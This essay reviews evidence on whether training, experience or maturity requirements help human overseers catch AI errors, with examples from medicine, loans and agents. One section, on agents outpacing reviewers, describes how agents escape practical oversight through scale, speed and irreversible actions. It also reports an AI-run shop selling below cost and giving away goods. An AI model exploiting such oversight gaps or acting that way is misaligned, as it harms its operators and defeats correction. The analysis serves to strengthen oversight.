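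The radiologists contributed roughly 570 correct overrides, but the article does not report how many of the AI's errors they missed. They caught about 95 percent of the errors if they missed 30, but only 50 percent if they missed 570. The article also does not compare older radiologists with younger ones.

It also contains the best argument against using age as a guide: "Age confers nothing on its own." Automation bias affects experts as readily as novices, and senior executives may be especially exposed, because long experience gives them more reasons to think a polished answer is right.

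In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) sort the harms of AI by the user's stage of life. They argue that people over 65 become less able to judge what an AI system is and what its limits are, while keeping authority over their money and medical care. They also argue that people between 26 and 64 have the most power to turn an AI error into real harm, but receive the least scrutiny. Williams and Scurrell write about users in general rather than trained overseers, and because they treat everyone from 26 to 64 as one group, they don't establish whether a 58-year-old oversees better than a 32-year-old.

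### Stages of adult development

In his theory of how judgement matures, the psychologist Robert Kegan holds that adults can change how they make sense of the world as well as what they know. Minds at Work's *Our Thinking* presents three forms of adult mind. A "socialized" mind takes its standards largely from other people, a "self-authoring" mind has its own, and a "self-transforming" mind can also examine the limits of those standards. In oversight, a reviewer with a socialized mind might approve what the manager expects, one with a self-authoring mind might object, and one with a self-transforming mind might also check whether the objection is sound.

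Published work that makes this link for overseers is hard to find. The nearest paper, *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026), cites Kegan but is about AI agents. It argues that organisations wrongly treat agents as if they matured like people, and so trust them more as they become more capable. It also notes a criticism relevant to human overseers, that theories like Kegan's treat a Western ideal of independent self-government as the natural end of development.

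Threshold Intelligence's *The Conscientia Policy Lens*, a page on a personal project site by Shari Read, makes the most direct call for a requirement. It does not name Kegan, but it proposes that legislators, regulators, executives and developers who make major decisions about AI should have to demonstrate "attentional and ethical development" as a condition of legitimacy. It looks at nine countries and concludes that current AI governance neglects this kind of development. But it offers no test and concedes that the practical meaning of the requirement "needs to be built". Applying the requirement to elected legislators is also hard to reconcile with democracy, since an examiner could disqualify someone voters had chosen.

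Making stages of adult development a job requirement would need its own evidence. *Psychological development in adulthood and coaching* (Bachkirova, 2018) explains that the main purpose of adult development theories was to understand human nature and individual differences, and that practical applications came later.

### Defining and measuring the ability

Saying that metacognitive readiness makes oversight good is circular if the term means whatever good overseers have. Chraibi Kaadoud's proposed criteria are cognitive calibration, resistance to automation bias, and capacity to detect errors. The last two have this problem because they describe success at oversight itself, and a bank could measure much of that success through the detection rate without any theory of metacognition.

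Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose two reviewers each check 200 loan refusals, of which 20 are wrong. The first catches 14 of the errors and feels sure about every decision. The second catches only 12 but marks 30 other cases as doubtful, including 6 of the 8 errors they missed. If a senior colleague then decides the doubtful cases correctly, the bank catches 18 errors with the second reviewer and 14 with the first. Good calibration can therefore make up for a lower detection rate, provided a more skilled colleague is available to review the doubtful cases.

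Psychologists usually measure this kind of self-knowledge by having people make many two-way choices and rate their confidence in each. The most widely used measure is

M-Ratio = meta-*d*′ / *d*′

Here *d*′ measures how well the person tells the two options apart, and meta-*d*′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means their confidence is about as informative as expected from their performance.

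*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) examined 17 measures of metacognition. All were valid, in the sense that scores fell when Rahnev corrupted the confidence ratings as a test. They were also consistent within a dataset when it included at least 100 decisions, but they were much less stable between days. Even with 400 decisions, the M-Ratio had a between-day reliability of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 usually counts as poor. The best measure reached 0.75, but it depended strongly on how well people did the task. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) analysed data from 6,912 people and found no measure that was independent of task performance.

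Rahnev's result on stability comes from a single set of 70 people doing a laboratory task, so it may not hold for professionals, but it should still concern anyone who wants to certify overseers this way. At five minutes per loan file, 400 decisions would take more than 33 hours, and the score might be quite different the next day. In the same data, *d*′ had a reliability of 0.84, so an examiner would probably learn more by measuring directly how well reviewers tell the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones.

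### Whether it predicts good oversight and can be taught

Evidence that metacognition helps people catch AI errors is thin and mixed. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 completed a questionnaire about how they monitor their own thinking, then solved six science problems with a chatbot. Their questionnaire scores did not robustly predict how they handled the chatbot's answers or how well they did. An earlier study led by Abdelghani had found a link. Neither study is a strong test of the theory, because a questionnaire records what people believe about their own thinking, and people with poor self-knowledge are likely to misjudge it. Teenagers solving science problems are also a poor stand-in for trained overseers.

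*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 participants, some of whom received feedback designed to make them reflect on their own thinking. The feedback led them to hand over less to an AI assistant. But the groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted their final test scores, or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The feedback seems to have changed people's habits without improving their self-knowledge, though better habits may be enough for oversight.

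Supporters can rightly reply that a single experiment can't test something that takes years to develop, but they don't offer a long-term study of overseers either. *Judgment Before Policy* (Dey, 2026), an article about business school deans, describes self-awareness as a capability that grows through reflection, feedback and experience, but presents no data on how much self-awareness grows or whether it improves decisions about AI.

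Many overseers never learn whether their decisions were right. A recruiter does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, and a bank does not see whether a refused customer would have repaid. Ten years of such work could make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate.

### Screening people for maturity

A rule that demanded mature judgement could easily be used to exclude people. An employer might treat age as a sign of wisdom and pass over a capable 30-year-old, although EU law restricts age discrimination at work. If metacognitive skills depend on schooling and feedback, as Chraibi Kaadoud's third claim suggests, testing for them would favour candidates from well-funded schools and employers. Someone who explains a decision through duties to a group rather than personal principles could score lower on a test of Kegan's stages, even if they catch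 just as many errors.

Chraibi Kaadoud replies that metacognition is a "situational skill", not a personality trait or a measure of anyone's worth. It depends on context, training, mental load and working conditions. An experienced surgeon may judge their own limits very well in the operating theatre but be as vulnerable as a novice when using an opaque AI system without training.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to rank people by maturity, and it fits the unstable scores that Rahnev found. But it weakens the case for long preparation. If readiness changes with workload and the tool in use, a certificate earned in the spring is weak evidence of readiness on a busy Friday in the autumn, and judgement built up in one job may not transfer to another. Xie and Cullen's argument that human judgement outlasts each generation of technology depends on that transfer. The reply therefore supports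 changing working conditions and practising with the particular system at least as much as it supports years of personal development.

### What a requirement could look like

The more practical proposals concern the job rather than the person's character. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system. It also wants organisations to provide structured practice without AI, since people can lose skills that they no longer use. For the bank's loan reviewers, a rule that combined these ideas with mentoring might require:

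- **Supervised practice.** For six months, a new reviewer decides some applications before seeing the AI's recommendation, and an experienced reviewer checks the results.
- **Mentoring.** Every month, the two discuss cases in which the new reviewer felt unsure or under pressure to agree.
- **Review of past decisions.** Every quarter, a colleague who does not know the original outcome decides a sample of the reviewer's cases again, including ones where the reviewer accepted the AI's recommendation. The reviewer then compares their confidence at the time with the result.

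An inspector could easily check whether the meetings took place. The quarterly reviews would be more informative, because they would give the reviewer some of the missing feedback and show whether they were improving. The main obstacle is finding mentors. A small lender may have no experienced reviewer, and if every bank relies on AI for long enough, fewer people will have learned to judge loans without it.

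Other professions already have such requirements. American doctors who read mammograms, for example, must do supervised readings. The main AI rules in the EU, the United States, China, Canada, South Korea, Britain and Australia do not appear to require supervised practice, mentoring or regular review of an overseer's past decisions. The override records in Canada's 2024 draft could support such reviews, but the draft does not require departments to discuss the records with the official concerned.

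The World Economic Forum's article on judgement cites Vietnam as a possible exception. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that control AI. The article infers that an organisation might break this law by letting its staff's judgement decline. That reading is a stretch, because a court would have to treat a ban on obstruction as a duty to keep people in practice.

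## The case that training cannot make oversight work

Some critics reject the assumption that courses, examinations and years of mentoring can prepare a person to catch an AI system's errors. They argue that competence rules wrongly put the burden on the last person in the process, rather than on the organisation that chose the system, set the workload and decided that a human check would make the system acceptable.

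### Policies that expect too much of people

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, bases this argument on the review of 41 policies that Sterz and colleagues cite. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green concludes from the research that people mostly cannot, because they follow wrong recommendations, reject right ones and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly. Agencies also tend to adopt algorithms that outperform their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct them. In Green's view, training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

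Working conditions also make oversight harder. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) gives the example of people who must review many Gmail account bans on a tight schedule.

If Green is right, requiring oversight can do harm as well as fail to help, because it lets an agency adopt a system it would otherwise have to reject. Few people would accept a tool that sometimes cites the wrong Nevada law if its rulings took effect unchecked, but a referee's signature makes the same tool look acceptable. If the referee catches few of the errors, claimants are still exposed to most of them, and the agency and its supplier can blame the referee. Nevada's contract counts a ruling as a success when state workers judge it correct, so if those workers are the referees, the errors they miss could hide the problem by raising the tool's score.

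Green therefore proposes moving the main responsibility from the overseer to the institution, in two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public must then be able to review that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

Unlike an examination for overseers, this tests the whole arrangement. In Nevada, the agency would have to try out the tool with real referees and files, in the time it plans to allow them. If the referees missed too many errors, the agency would have to change the plan or drop it.

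The proposal still holds if oversight sometimes works. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught many of an algorithm's errors. An agency with staff like that could present its results and go ahead. But the proposal is about government, and a private bank has no obvious public body to approve its credit system. The evidence would also go out of date whenever the supplier changed the model.

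### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) supports Green's demand for evidence but points out that testers often can't agree on whether a decision was fair, though they can agree on whether a ruling cites the wrong law. A written justification may therefore create an illusion of certainty. Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes fail and proposes designing institutions to limit the damage.

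The idea comes from democratic theory. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argues that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers assume that officials may abuse their position. Laux condenses Sztompka's list of such safeguards into six principles for AI oversight.

| Principle | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Justification | The organisation explains why it uses the system and tests how well its overseers perform |
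| Periodical mandates | Auditors rotate, so that they do not depend on repeat business from one developer |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together, so that one person's bias or bad motive counts for less |
| Limited competence of institutions ("competence" here means legal power) | No oversight body has all the power, and bodies with similar expertise check one another |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can complain, appeal or sue when oversight fails |
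| Transparency | The organisation publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers do |

Laux applies these principles both to people who help make the original decision, such as a doctor using a diagnostic tool, and to auditors and appeal bodies. Either group may lack competence or have bad incentives.

Laux considers the principles more reliable against bad incentives than against lack of competence. Rotating auditors makes it harder for a developer to win them over, but it also removes people who have just learned how the system works. Group decisions can cancel out individual errors or amplify them. Laux also doubts that the EU's rule requiring two people to confirm a biometric match improves accuracy, because two people are usually too few to benefit from combining their judgements. The rule makes more sense as protection against one person's bad motives.

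Institutional design does not replace competence. The principle of justification still requires overseers to be competent, and Laux wants European standards to make organisations disclose how well their overseers perform.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can play the reverse role, protecting the system's reputation by taking the blame for outcomes the operator had little control over.

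Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been "a minor incident". Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

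The operators made mistakes, as Elish acknowledges, and better preparation might have led them to suspect the valve. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed reactor operators in 1979, so their qualifications did not make up for a misleading control room. One of the commission's central recommendations was to design controls around the people who use them.

The pattern can recur with AI. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention turned to the safety driver, who risked a charge of vehicular manslaughter. Fink sees a similar danger in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, according to a legal analysis reported in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they cannot realistically prevent, while other safeguards weaken because the overseer is there.

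Competence rules could make this worse. A company with a signed attendance list can argue that it prepared its reviewer properly and that the reviewer must have been careless. But attending training does not give the reviewer a real chance to find the error, and Sterz and colleagues would not hold the reviewer morally responsible without that chance. A fair investigation would therefore examine the reviewer's workload, display and override permissions as well as the training file.

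A human overseer can also protect a system's reputation before anything goes wrong. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a person receives information from a machine and sends instructions back. A system that scores loan applications often has no such loop, and readers can't tell from the phrase what the person sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything.

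Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of it. Nevada promises that a referee reviews every ruling, which addresses the intended effect, but the agency's published account of the project gives no evidence that the reviews have that effect. Wilson and colleagues do not establish how common humanwashing is. They propose surveys and workplace observation to learn what people "in the loop" actually do.

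### Agents that act faster than people can follow

Green, Laux and Elish wrote before companies widely used AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little human involvement. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that these systems undermine Article 14 itself. The abilities it lists are useful only if an overseer can follow the system's behaviour in real time and then stop or reverse it. With agents, both conditions often fail:

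- Agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, and several may interact or start further agents of their own. Researchers also have a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions.
- An emergency switch that shuts the system down at certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may cause harm in a way that nobody listed.
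- Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to. There may be none once the agent has taken an action with irreversible effects.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The problem was a pattern of behaviour rather than one wrong output, so someone who approved the sales one by one, without seeing what the stock had cost, might have found nothing to correct.

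A made-up example shows why training cannot solve the problem of scale. Suppose an online shop's agents handle 10,000 refund requests a day and take six actions on each, such as reading an email or issuing a payment. That makes 60,000 actions a day. An employee who checks one action a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so the shop would need 125 employees to check them all. With one employee, the shop would catch less than 1 percent of the agents' errors, even if that employee spotted every error in the actions they checked. Training could improve those checks, but it would not give the employee time to check the rest.

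According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act requires providers to build in or specify oversight measures, but it is unclear whether deployers must carry out complex ones. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign competent people. The shop could therefore hire a well-qualified overseer and leave them with nothing practical to do.

One reply is to redesign the work so that people see fewer, more important actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes software that holds an action for approval while the agent continues with tasks that do not depend on it. If the shop held only refunds above €500, and these made up 1 percent of requests, one employee would have almost five minutes for each. Someone would still have to choose the €500 limit and check totals to see whether the agents were wrongly refusing thousands of smaller refunds.

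*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) offers a related reply, that people can oversee agents in advance, in a way compatible with Article 14. Baum and Laux likewise think that a person who monitors a process and can step in may protect people better than one who clicks "approve" on every case. In both replies, the overseer sets limits and spots patterns instead of checking outputs, so a course on reviewing single cases would be poor preparation.

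### Overseers who are less accurate than the system

Even an overseer with plenty of time may be worse at the task than the system. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions, which showed that the AI's answers were right.

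The same thing happened on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists rechecked answers that six well-known tests had counted as wrong. In the three tests based on public sources, the physicists attributed only four of 152 apparent errors to the model and traced the other 148 to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or poor automatic marking. One automatic marker gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

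An expert's disagreement with an AI system is weaker evidence of an AI error than it used to be. Suppose a system gets 98 percent of yes-or-no decisions right, its overseer would get 90 percent right alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 116 times, and the system will be right in 98 of these. If the overseer always overrode the system, accuracy would fall to 90 percent, and if they always deferred to it, they would correct none of its errors.

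Competence here means being able to recognise the other 18 cases. An overseer can do that without being better than the system at the whole task, because checking a particular point can be much easier than producing the answer. In one of the physics problems, an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. A reader could notice this by comparing the agent's data with the question's, without solving the problem. Similarly, a Nevada referee can look up a cited statute even if the tool decides more appeals correctly than the referee would.

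The physicists could also settle their disputes by redoing the calculation, which a recruiter who disagrees with a ranking cannot do. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies, which found that adding a person tended to worsen performance where the AI was better than the person. That finding is an average across many kinds of task and does not show what trained overseers could achieve, but it is a good reason to teach overseers when to leave an output alone.

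In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase risks or harm the system's performance, but the final Article 14 omits this exception. In aviation, according to Laux, Airbus lets automation overrule the pilot in some situations to prevent human error, while Boeing lets the pilot overrule the automation.

Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. For Laux, its essence is that people keep control of the technology, and even a more accurate system needs someone to decide what it is for. Chandra and colleagues find that current agents calculate extremely well but still need experts to choose worthwhile problems and set the direction of research. A bank's lending system may predict repayment better than any employee, but its managers still have to decide how many good customers the system may turn away to avoid one bad loan.

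### Insufficient or useless

The evidence that training is insufficient is much stronger than the evidence that it is useless. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the overseer in the shop example has too little time. Training could not have removed either obstacle, but neither case shows that it would fail where people have good information and enough time. For Green, how far training and other changes can improve oversight is an open empirical question.

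Institutions designed to replace the individual overseer still need competent people. Under Green's proposal, someone has to plant realistic errors in test files, and the public needs experts who can spot a trial that makes the oversight look better than it is. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that enforcing the AI Act for AI agents requires deep technical expertise, which governments struggle to supply. Gaube and colleagues want organisations to evaluate whether their oversight works, and to count the risks that human intervention adds as well as those it reduces.

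*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight mainly as a problem of organisational design, but still includes competence among its five principles, along with a clear role, authority and information at the moment of decision. Competence, as it describes it, involves training on cases known to be wrong. It also lists measures that change the work, such as checking a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI. Whoever does that check must be able to recognise what the reviewer missed.

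A trial of the kind Green wants could show whether training helps. Nevada could, for example, give referees old appeals with planted errors, train half the referees on the tool's known faults, and allow either 10 or 30 minutes per case. If the untrained referees caught 20 percent of the errors in 10 minutes and the trained ones 25 percent, training would look almost worthless. If they caught 35 and 65 percent in 30 minutes, the same training would be valuable, but only with the extra time. The agency would then have to pay for both the training and the time, or explain to the public why it was going ahead without them. If the trained referees did no better even with 30 minutes, the money would be better spent on, say, making the tool list every document it had read.

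## Whether training helps people catch AI errors

Trials that test training on working overseers, like the one outlined for Nevada, are hard to find. Researchers have mostly tested doctors, management consultants, cadets, school pupils and online volunteers, usually for an hour or two, and their results conflict. Some of the conflict disappears when studies report both the detection rate and the false override rate. Several kinds of training make people more suspicious of AI in general, but fewer help them tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

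### How far wrong advice pulls people

Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to diagnose tears of a knee ligament from MRI scans, with and without help from AI. According to Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors the clinicians made with AI. At that rate, a clinician who misread 20 of 200 scans would have misread about nine of them because of the AI.

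Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect at different levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists in the study rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Reader's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
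|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases could not have told which readers would reject a wrong one. Long experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

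Smaller studies also suggest that people who know the subject are less likely to follow wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were less than a tenth as high among the more advanced residents. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors followed wrong AI suggestions about tutoring less often than lay participants did. These studies could not assign experience at random, and people who stay in a profession may differ from beginners in other ways. They also concern knowledge of mammograms or tutoring, which a course on AI does not teach.

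Explanations from an AI system do not reliably help people catch its errors. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow its mistakes.

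### Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course

Critics of training can most directly cite a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

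Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical resources and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). A randomly chosen half received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which version. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps.

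The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages appear to cover all six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the faulty advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 percentage points.

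*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, though they were free to ignore it. Errors persisted after a course that included critical evaluation and was far longer than most employees are likely to get.

The trial does not show whether the course helped, because it included no untrained doctors. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's public registration, states that every participant would complete the training first. Researchers randomized only who received the faulty advice. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points from the same errors, rather than the 14 that trained doctors lost, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would need four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with either sound or faulty advice. A fifth group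 without AI would show whether faulty advice makes doctors do worse than they would alone.

Summaries of this research can blur the distinction. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk notice from the Saudi university KAUST, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", although the comparison group also had ChatGPT. It also credits an AI literacy course with a 27.5-point gain in an earlier trial. That trial appears to be *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 doctors had AI training. Its registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, shows that the researchers set out to compare trained doctors with and without ChatGPT, so the gain is evidence that ChatGPT helps trained doctors and doesn't show whether the training helped.

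In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested giving doctors help at the moment of decision. They gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

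A cue on the screen can therefore prevent some of the errors that remain after training. But it works partly by directing doctors to the doubtful cases, and overseers need to be able to spot those themselves when no cue is available. The light may also stay green when ChatGPT is wrong, if the three rating models make the same mistake.

### Trained and untrained people compared

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) varied training among professionals in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with the Boston Consulting Group. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists the experiment among tests of reliance on AI. For one task, the researchers designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. About 84 percent of the consultants who worked without AI solved it correctly, compared with about 70 percent of those who had GPT-4 and about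 60 percent of those who had GPT-4 and a short lesson in how to prompt it.

The lesson seems to have done harm, perhaps because it taught consultants to get more out of the tool and made them confident in the result. This supports Velasco and colleagues' warning about training aimed at productivity. It is not evidence against teaching people about AI failures, since that was not the lesson's main purpose.

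Teaching people about AI's limits can go wrong in the opposite direction. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The longer text also explained how ChatGPT works, its risks and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles. For each puzzle, they saw a recommendation from ChatGPT and decided whether to use it. Four of the eight recommendations were wrong.

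Pupils with the longer text rejected 51.3 percent of the wrong recommendations, against 44.1 percent in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the correct ones, against 19.1 percent, a statistically significant difference. If the same rates applied to a system that is right nine times in ten, these pupils would catch less than one extra error in every 100 cases and reject 16 more correct answers than the control group.

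If Puppart and Aru had measured only detection, the text might have looked mildly useful. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile gain in detection, and pupils spent only about four minutes on the longer text. Puppart and Aru also excluded five pupils who skimmed it in under 30 seconds, whereas an employer's results would include staff who do the same.

Other teaching has worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, so a lesson's length alone does not explain the difference in results.

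Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' questionnaires about their own thinking predicted little, but a two-hour workshop gave clearer results. Pupils were taught why language models make mistakes, then practised judging answers, working out what was missing and revising their requests. Two days later, pupils solved science problems with a chatbot; 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

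The workshop group accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly better on the problems. The two groups accepted good prompts at about the same rate (74.4 percent in the workshop group and 79.2 percent in the other), so the workshop did not seem to produce blanket distrust.

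School timetables, rather than chance, determined which classes attended, and another 27 pupils who had attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The pupils could also improve the chatbot's answer by asking again, whereas a loan reviewer often receives a finished recommendation and has to find the fault in it.

### Warnings and general knowledge of AI

Warning people about automation bias is an old remedy from aviation research. Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to fully process what they have. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues used a simulated flight task to test whether training could counter this. Training about the bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong directive from the system, but not errors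 of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system raises no alarm. Working in pairs did not reduce either type of error.

This difference could determine how much a warning helps the Nevada referee. A warning might prompt the referee to look up a statute that the draft ruling cites, but it would do less to help the referee notice a document that the tool never mentioned.

Reminders attached to each answer have had mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three aids, including a disclaimer, on people who used a language model's advice for law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. The aids reduced over-reliance but generally did not make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. Puppart and Aru summarise the disclaimer's effect more favourably, saying it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

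Training can easily raise people's ratings of their own general AI literacy. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants in an online tutorial played the part of a language model in training. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, while trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. The pupils who read Puppart and Aru's longer text also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but they made more wrong decisions about its advice than that study's control group.

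Surveys suggest that people with a moderate background in AI rely on it more than people with very little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aeroplanes as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

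These results may mean that a little knowledge of AI leads people to trust it too much. If so, a short course could move complete beginners towards the most trusting group. However, the figures count every switch, including sensible ones, and Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone. Their measure of background combines knowledge with coding, use of AI applications and exposure to news about AI. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the survey offers little evidence about experts.

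In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often, and switched more readily when the adviser had a record of extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as some evidence that military education and exposure to AI produce better-calibrated trust, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

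The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the aeroplanes in the practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the comparison group, barely better than guessing. Someone who can recognise the aeroplane has less reason to take advice, whatever they know about AI. The comparison is therefore at least as consistent with the mammogram results as with the idea that courses on AI help.

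### Knowing how one system fails

The evidence is stronger for telling people where a system goes wrong than for giving them general warnings. In 2021, Chiang and Yin tested a short text cautioning participants that AI performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. Puppart and Aru report that the text significantly reduced over-reliance.

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 participants classify reviews, satellite images and birds with help from AI. Some participants also read descriptions of how well the AI handled particular groups of cases. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was accurate, which a general warning gives them no reason to do.

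Knowing about a specific fault can help a reviewer find far more errors than knowing only the overall error rate. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 loan refusals are wrong, and 60 of these errors come from merged credit records. All 60 are among the 80 files that list two addresses. A reviewer who knows this can find the 60 errors by reading those 80 files closely. A reviewer who knows only that one refusal in ten is wrong would find about eight errors in 80 files picked at random.

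The first reviewer might still miss the other 40 errors, and could read the remaining files less carefully because they look safe. Occasionally checking files closely when they don't look suspicious would reduce this risk.

### Practice with failures and feedback

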